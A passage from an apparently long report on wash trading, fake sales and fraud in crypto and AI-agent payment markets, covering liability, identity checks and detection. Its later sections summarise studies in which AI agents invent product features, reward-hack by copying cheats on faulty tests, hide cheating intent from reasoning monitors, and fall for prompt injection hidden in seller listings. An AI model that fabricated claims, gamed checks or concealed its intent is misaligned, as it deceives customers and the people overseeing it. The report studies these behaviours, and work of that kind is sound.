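The $2.6 billion is an estimate from the blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis, as reported by CryptoRank, and may be far too low. Fortune (2024) cites independent analysts who think 50% or more of crypto trading is inflated, especially on offshore exchanges. Half of all crypto trading would be worth trillions of dollars a year, so the two estimates can't be measuring the same thing.

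The table shows a pattern in whom prosecutors chose. The token and rug-pull cases have identifiable buyers who lost money, whereas the losses from reward farming on LooksRare fell on the marketplace and its users, and LooksRare had offered to pay for volume. The table doesn't give a rate of prosecution, because one person may be behind hundreds of wash-traded NFTs or thousands of wallets, and it leaves out cases in other countries and by other US agencies.

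Airdrop farmers have a further defence. The student's 300 wallets all met the project's condition, and the student may never have claimed that they belonged to 300 people. A project would have a much clearer case if it made each claimant declare that they had only one wallet, because a false declaration is a lie told to obtain something of value.

### Two programs that traded with each other

The nearest crypto case to an agent acting on its own is the order against Coinbase by the US futures regulator, the CFTC (2021). From January 2015 to September 2018, Coinbase ran two trading programs, Hedger and Replicator, on its own exchange. They had separate purposes, but their orders sometimes matched, so Coinbase bought from itself. It then published the trades and passed them to companies that calculated bitcoin price indexes. Coinbase told customers in its rules that it traded on the exchange,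 but not that it ran more than one program.

The CFTC charged Coinbase with reckless false reporting, so the agency didn't have to show that anyone had intended the programs to trade with each other. Coinbase was responsible because it ran both programs and published misleading figures without taking enough care.

The order also covered deliberate wash trading. Over six weeks in 2016, an employee placed matching orders to buy and sell litecoin, another cryptocurrency. The CFTC held Coinbase liable as the employee's principal. Coinbase settled both charges for $6.5 million, so no court tested the CFTC's reasoning.

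The reporting charge fits AI agents better than the charge about the employee. Suppose a food company owns Grain Watch, an agent that sells wheat price data, and a purchasing agent that buys this data from the cheapest seller. The purchasing agent picks Grain Watch 20,000 times a month. Nobody planned this, and both agents are doing useful work. But if the company tells investors that Grain Watch makes 20,000 sales a month without mentioning that the company itself is the customer, it has done roughly what Coinbase did.

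The employee's case is harder to apply to AI agents because the law can hold an employee responsible as well as the employer. An AI agent isn't a legal person, and courts have no settled way to decide whether software intended to deceive, so a prosecutor would have to prove what the people who ran it intended or knew.

### Owner, operator, developer or marketplace?

Reid and colleagues describe an agent as an AI model plus software that turns the model's output into actions and gives it tools. These parts may come from different companies. Suppose the owner of Grain Watch pays a hosting platform to run the agent on a third company's model, and lists the agent in a public catalogue. The owner tells it to increase sales, and the agent opens 50 wallets, funds them and uses them to buy thousands of wheat prices from itself.

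The owner is the first person to consider holding responsible, because the agent was following the owner's goal and the owner benefits from the result. If the owner told the agent to fake the sales, the owner is in much the same position as the token companies that hired Gotbit. If the owner asked only for more sales, fraud would be hard to prove, at least until the owner learned that the sales were fake and kept advertising them. But a regulator or a cheated customer might need to show only that the owner was careless.

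Courts have been unsympathetic to companies that blame their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot wrongly told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but California has had a similar law since January 2026. Defendants there who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it.

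The operator, here the hosting platform, would be exposed to liability if it sold the fraud as a feature. MyTrade's clients used a dashboard setting labelled "Volume Support" to choose how much daily wash trading they wanted. A platform that offered a similar setting for agents would closely resemble MyTrade. A platform that only runs the agents its customers configure has a better defence, but it weakens that defence if it can see 50 wallets paying their own funder and does nothing.

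The model's developer knows least about any one sale, but it can change how the model behaves for every customer. If a model regularly responded to "increase sales" by inventing buyers, and the developer knew this, there would be a reasonable case for holding the developer partly responsible. That case is weaker for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't correct copies that other people run. Product liability law is a poor fit. The European Union's 2024 directive treats software as a product, but it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not money wasted on a worthless service.

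Marketplaces have mostly avoided penalties so far. Saitama's market makers allegedly traded on BitMart, LBank and XT.com, but none of these exchanges was among the 18 defendants. Coinbase paid because it made the trades and published the figures itself. By that standard, a catalogue of agent services would be safe if it only listed Grain Watch, but at risk if it ranked sellers by sales it knew were fake and presented the ranking as real demand.

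Reid and colleagues sort agent deployments by how much governance the parties share. Agents that meet on public infrastructure, with no central authority, are in the least governed of the three tiers, where any one organisation is least able to put the controls in place itself. They mainly analyse failures that arise when agents interact, and leave out cases where a human principal breaks agreed rules. Their analysis would help the food company whose two agents traded by accident, but not customers whom an agent's owner deliberately cheated.

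### Are fake sales of a service illegal?

In the United States, commodities law explicitly bans wash sales only in futures, options and swaps, and securities law has a similar ban for investments such as shares. A one-cent payment for a wheat price probably falls under neither ban. The CFTC used broader rules against deception and false reporting in commodity markets to act on Coinbase's bitcoin and litecoin trades, but those rules would also be hard to apply to a web service.

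Wire fraud is more flexible because it covers any scheme to get money or property through false statements sent electronically, whatever the product. The three California indictments from 2025 charged only wire fraud and conspiracy to commit it, so prosecutors didn't have to prove that the tokens were securities.

Whether fake x402 payments are fraud therefore depends on what the owner does with them. If Grain Watch's owner pays Grain Watch from 50 wallets and tells nobody, there is no victim. A platform that recycles its customers' prepaid credit, as AIsa may do, produces the same pattern for an honest reason. The owner risks a fraud charge if the payments help persuade someone to hand over money, for example if a project cites them to sell its own token. Chastain's appeal suggests that a higher place in a ranking may not count as property, so prosecutors would do better to point to the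 money that deceived customers or investors paid.

A US rule in force since October 2024 bans businesses from creating or buying reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product. Most ERC-8004 ratings come with no evidence that the reviewer used the agent, so an agent's owner who wrote them from spare wallets might break the rule. But the rule covers consumer reviews, and a court might not count a rating that one company's software gives another's as one.

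Even where the law applies, the sums are small. Ling and colleagues' highest estimate for the genuine x402 economy on Base over nine months was $20.3 million, less than Hay and Mayo allegedly took alone. A prosecutor with limited time has little reason to pursue someone who sold bad wheat prices for a cent each, and a customer would spend more on postage than the refund is worth. Somebody would have to combine thousands of complaints to make a case worthwhile, which requires knowing that the same person was behind all of them.

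### Tying an agent to a verified owner

Card networks have begun to register agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, verifies agents before they can make payments and gives them tokens to use in place of a card number. With Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced that October, an approved agent signs its requests to a shop, and the shop checks the signature against keys that Visa publishes. Both build on the card system, in which a bank has already checked the cardholder's identity and can reverse a payment.

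This makes a ban harder to escape. Someone who loses a card account can't replace it in seconds, as they could a wallet, because the next bank will also ask for identification. But these programmes mainly help shops tell an approved shopping agent from an unknown bot. Fraud in agent markets usually involves sellers, and a card network relies on each seller's bank to check the seller.

"Know your agent" proposals, named after the know-your-customer checks that banks must make, would extend such checks to markets where agents pay in stablecoins. An issuer would verify an agent's owner and attach a signed credential to the agent's key. Buyers could refuse to deal with agents that had no credential, and the issuer could keep the owner's name private unless a court asked for it. The credential would have to lapse if the owner sold the agent, because otherwise the new owner would trade under the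 previous owner's identity.

In the Frosties case, identity records at an exchange led investigators to the sellers. A credential could likewise lead them to an agent's owner without anyone going undercover. It would also let a marketplace ban an owner instead of a wallet. But it wouldn't show whether a payment was genuine, since a verified owner can still buy from itself.

Fraudsters can also use other people's identities. The indictment of Hay and Mayo alleges that they falsely named other people as the owners of their projects, or caused others to do so. When a project manager exposed them, they allegedly harassed him and his parents. A stand-in would pass a check that asks only for a real person's documents, so the issuer would need to know who receives the money as well as who signed the form.

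Verification is also optional on an open protocol. A seller that a catalogue drops for having no credential can keep trading, so the requirement works only if enough buyers' agents refuse to pay unverified sellers. A buyer looking for the cheapest wheat price may pay one anyway. If the owner is abroad, a verified name may lead only to a long extradition case, and no prosecutor would start one over a few dollars.

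## What do AI agents change that the crypto record cannot show?

Crypto investigators could treat scripted, synchronised wallets as a warning sign because most honest customers traded by hand. That sign is much weaker among AI agents, since honest agents also run on schedules and one owner may have good reason to run hundreds of them. Experiments also suggest that AI buyers rely heavily on sellers' claims, and that AI sellers sometimes cheat without being told to. But these results come from simulations, and most of the fraud measured in agent markets so far looks like the work of people running scripts, as in crypto.

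### When automation stops being a clue

Liu and Zhu built their airdrop detector on the assumption that an ordinary user has only a few accounts. They call a person who operates many accounts by hand a "manual bot" because the accounts still behave alike. A company with 300 purchasing agents would look fraudulent by both measures, the number of accounts and their similar behavior, without doing anything wrong.

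Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, shows how many agents one person may have. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes an exposed database with 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per person. Nansen's airdrop screen looked mainly for operations with around 20 connected wallets, so the average Moltbook owner had more than four times as many identities as a typical target. The average may hide large differences, because anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop. Crypto's sybil hunters worried about programs passing for people, but on Moltbook people could also pass for agents, because the site had no way to check that an "agent" was AI.

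Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate agents that acted on their own from those that a person was prompting. OpenClaw, the software behind Moltbook's agents, wakes an agent on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals. Li scored each account by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4 and 4 hours score 0, while gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours score above 1. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced.

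A crypto analyst would interpret those scores the opposite way. Ling and colleagues found that the wallets behind fictitious x402 payments were active almost evenly around the clock, while the customers of listed services were not. In both studies, steady timing suggests that software is in control, but it suggests fraud only if the honest customers are people.

Timing isn't a reliable sign of autonomy either. An agent that woke every four hours and posted once each time would post six times a day, but the accounts Li classified as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times. Many of them probably weren't following the schedule the method relies on, and a script on a timer would get the same score as an agent. Li also found no association between an account's timing and its posts' content or its owner's profile. Li takes this to mean that the three signals measure different things, but it could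 also mean that timing is a poor indicator of human involvement.

*Form Without Function* (2026) studied 100 of Moltbook's most active agents and found that 99 had irregular timing. It still concluded that they were automated, because the median gap between their actions was under four minutes. An agent that reacts to other agents' posts will act at irregular times even if no person is involved, and so will an agent that buys a wheat price whenever a customer asks for one.

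Investigators can still find accounts that work together. Four Moltbook accounts posted 131,399 comments, about 32% of those Li analysed, nearly all on one day. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds, and Li concludes that one person ran all four. But their comments were less alike than those of ordinary accounts, so a search for repeated text would probably have missed them. Repeated templates were an obvious clue in the ERC-8004 registrations, but AI models make repetition easy to avoid.

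Proof that one party runs 300 agents is weaker evidence of abuse than it was for airdrops. If the agents buy 300 wheat prices from an unrelated seller, the sales are real, but if they leave 300 ratings, a website would be wrong to count them as 300 separate opinions. The agents are sybils only in the second case, so an enforcer has to ask what the system is counting.

### AI buyers in a simulated market

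A collector who buys a fake NFT has usually looked at the listing. When an AI agent does the shopping, a seller needs to persuade only the model, and a method that works on one copy may work on the agent of every customer who uses that model.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market that Microsoft built. Customers' AI agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, messaged the businesses' agents and paid for an order. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted certain items and amenities, and the researchers valued an order that met all of these requests at twice its average price. For example, a customer who pays $9 for a dish that costs $10 on average gains $11 if the restaurant has the live music they asked for, and loses $9 if it doesn't.

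When the agents received the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With 100 search results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. The extra results weren't fraudulent, but the finding suggests that a seller who floods a catalogue with fake listings could harm even buyers who never choose a fake one.

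The team then had some businesses cheat in their descriptions by inventing awards, claiming 50,000 satisfied customers or warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, hiding text that looks like an instruction to the model, such as an order to always pick this restaurant. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, though a strong injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two smaller open models often sent every payment to the business using the injection.

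Every model favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. The paper estimates that answering first gives a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although the advantage was only 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. A fraudster with no work to check or price can answer faster than an honest business. This bias matters more in markets where agents negotiate, because the basic x402 exchange has no stage for collecting competing offers. In a separate test with three identical businesses, the order of the search results made little difference to the leading models, but one small open model chose the third-listed business 57% to 67% of the time.

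### What a popularity claim is worth

Nobody has measured how many customers a fake payment count or rating attracts in a real agent market. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured a similar effect in the laboratory. They showed a model two matched products, added one sentence to the description of one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase is what the sentence is worth to the seller. They ran 113,472 trials with seven models, swapping the products' positions so that listing order wouldn't distort the result.

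| Sentence added to a pair of headphones | Extra price GPT-4o accepted | Extra price Claude Sonnet accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by over 1,000 customers | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Best-selling, chosen by over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% |
| #1 best-selling, chosen by over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 0% |

A 12.9% premium on a wheat price quote sold for one cent is about an eighth of a cent, so winning the sale matters much more than the premium. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with 10,000 customers in all 144 trials.

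A wash trader can manufacture this kind of claim. At Ling and colleagues' estimate of about a quarter of a cent in gas per payment, 10,000 purchases by a seller from itself would cost about $26, which the facilitator would normally pay. Buecheler and colleagues treated the claims as true and gave the models no reason to doubt them. It's sensible to prefer a product that 10,000 people have chosen, so the experiment shows what a seller could gain from a false claim that the buyer believes, not that the models are gullible. The models are older than those that many agents now use, and the premiums for strong claims moved by up to about 8 percentage points when the team reworded the task.

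### AI sellers that invent features

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had AI sellers write product listings. Each seller saw some of its product's real features and its rivals' listings, and the researchers checked every feature it added against the full product record. Although the sellers were instructed to be honest, the rate of fabrication under competitive pressure was between 63% and 80%. Some versions of the prompt also pushed them to win at all costs.

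AI buyers nearly always chose a listing with invented features over one for the same product without them. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so at least 95% of the time. This isn't surprising, since the buyers couldn't check the claims and a person might well have chosen the same way.

The team tried to deter the sellers in the simulation by having complaints lower a seller's reputation, which reduced its sales. This penalty alone barely changed how much the sellers fabricated. They fabricated much less only when the software also added a note, after their reputation fell, prompting them to reconsider what might have caused the drop. The penalty and note together cut fabrication by around 60 percentage points for two open models and by 17 to 34 points for two commercial ones.

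Crypto enforcement could rely on fraudsters to weigh costs against gains. LooksRare's wash traders knew what each trade cost and earned, and trading volume fell when the rewards fell. A fee or a fine might not deter an AI seller that doesn't connect its lost sales with its own listings, but it should still affect the owner if the owner checks the accounts.

A deposit did better in another simulation. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, let GPT-4o sellers choose what quality to make and what quality to advertise. An honest high-quality sale earned $4, and passing off a poor product as a good one earned $6. With only ratings to restrain them, sellers averaged 45.8 counterfeit sales per run, about 13% of the total. When sellers could back a listing with an $8 deposit, which a cheated buyer could claim for a $1 fee, the average fell to 14.0, or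 3%. On these numbers, a seller who posts a deposit earns more by being honest if buyers challenge more than a quarter of the fakes.

Cheating was always the more profitable choice in the market without deposits, so a pure profit-seeker would have cheated at a rate far above 13%. But the set-up made cheating easy to think of, because sellers had to enter true and advertised quality separately. There were only five runs, and their results varied widely.

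### Does cheating spread from agent to agent?

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents on reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code written just to pass the tests and told agents that couldn't finish to stop and explain why.

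Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the 68 single agents who saw the sentence, 30 cheated, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68 cases.

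When the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw the cheat copied it. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheat, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three rounds, the overall cheating rate was 12% with warnings from honest agents and 30% without them.

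The closest market equivalent is a catalogue that ranks services by completed payments. If Grain Watch's owner told the agent to sell more and mentioned how the ranking works, the agent could raise its rank by buying from itself, much as Vaid's agents passed the faulty test.

But Vaid's experiments differ from a market in ways that probably raise the rate of cheating. Honest code could never pass all the tests, whereas an honest seller can find customers. The agents were teammates who could open each other's working code, while competing sellers would see little more than each other's results. No customer lost money. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem.

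The habit of cheating also largely faded outside a single conversation. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. An agent that starts a new session for each customer may therefore carry little of the habit from one customer to the next.

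Behavior varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen an accepted cheat. Other models from the same company may not behave this way, since Vaid cites another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

If rejected cheats also spread in markets, publishing lists of wash traders could lead to more wash trading, because an agent researching how to raise its sales might find a list and copy the method. Nobody has tested this. Vaid suggests studying whether removing a rejected cheat from the record stops the spread, but nobody can remove a payment from a blockchain.

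### Mostly people with scripts, so far

The evidence so far mostly supports the view that agent markets have had ordinary crypto fraud under a new name. The three wallets behind most of the fictitious x402 payments were almost certainly running a script. Twelve accounts published the fake skills in the ClawHavoc campaign. Hodge attributed only a small part of the screened x402 money to AI agents. Wiz concluded that even Moltbook was "largely humans operating fleets of bots", and Li traced none of six viral topics there to an account with clearly regular timing.

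If the reply is right, the crypto record applies more directly than the experiments suggest, because people who want reward tokens will behave much as they did on LooksRare. But the reply can't be confirmed from the ledger, where a transfer looks the same whether a model or a script initiated it. An AI agent that had faked its own sales would be counted as a script.

The reply also covers only the people committing fraud. A person with a script can still sell to AI buyers, and scripts may work better on them than on people. A seller doesn't need AI to make up the 10,000 customers claimed in a listing.

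### Services that nobody can inspect

An NFT buyer can see on the ledger that the token arrived, but the ledger doesn't record a service bought through x402, and even the buyer may not know whether the service was any good. If Grain Watch sends a wheat price, the buyer can compare it with an exchange's published price. To judge weather forecasts, the buyer has to compare many of them with the weather that followed. A buyer may never learn that an agent's legal opinion was wrong.

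Reid and colleagues describe the same divide in what AI agents do well. Software can check code automatically and errors appear quickly, but checking legal work takes a qualified person, and long-term plans have no known right answer. Agents tend to be less reliable where their mistakes are harder to find.

This limits the two remedies from the simulations. Lei and colleagues revealed the true quality to the buyer after every purchase, so a cheated buyer always had grounds to claim the deposit. Yang and colleagues' penalty relied on complaints, and it failed in their simulations when misled buyers complained only slightly more often than satisfied ones, as buyers of legal opinions could normally do.

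### What enforcers gain

Enforcers are better able to catch cheating by AI agents than they were to catch NFT fraud when software can check the agents' work. Vaid's detector for cheating code was correct in 78% of its flags in the first experiment and, after a revision, in more than 99% in the next six. AI readers who didn't know which condition each agent was in confirmed the flags. The detector could check the code itself against a test known to be wrong, whereas wash trade detectors have to guess from patterns.

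An inspector could also buy the service. If each of the 50,390 x402 sellers in Ramji and colleagues' data charged one cent, the median payment, one sample from each would cost about $504. The inspector could ask for something impossible, like Vaid's faulty tests. For example, a seller that quotes a closing price for a day when the exchange was shut has made it up. One purchase would miss sellers that cheat only occasionally, and someone would have to decide what counts as a correct answer for each kind of service.

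Agents can also leave better evidence of intent than wallets do, because the software that turns a model's output into actions can record each instruction, message and payment. In the wash trading cases, the FBI had to get market makers to describe their methods on video. If Grain Watch opened 50 wallets to buy from itself, the log could show whether the owner had asked for that or only for more sales.

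An agent's log isn't public, and the owner or hosting company that holds it may prefer to delete it. The model's written reasoning is weaker evidence than the record of its actions. Some of Vaid's agents wrote that past records suggested the cheat was acceptable, but Vaid warns that these explanations can leave out the real causes. Vaid also cites research in which developers penalised models for showing an intent to cheat in their reasoning, and the models learned to hide the intent and kept cheating.

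Many agents depend on a company that runs their model, which gives enforcers a point of control that a blockchain lacks. The company can close a customer's account, and the agent stops working until its owner finds another model. Moltbook had similar control over its agents' logins, which nobody has over a crypto wallet. Before reopening after its security breach, it reset every agent's login, and each owner had to reconnect.

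None of the x402 or ERC-8004 studies measures how often a model provider has cut off a fraudulent agent, or whether doing so helped. A provider sees the text that passes through its model but may never see the payments. Owners can also avoid providers by running open models themselves. Vaid ran two on a single graphics processor, and both copied the cheat. Cutting off access to a model also doesn't stop a script that pays itself, because the script doesn't use a model.
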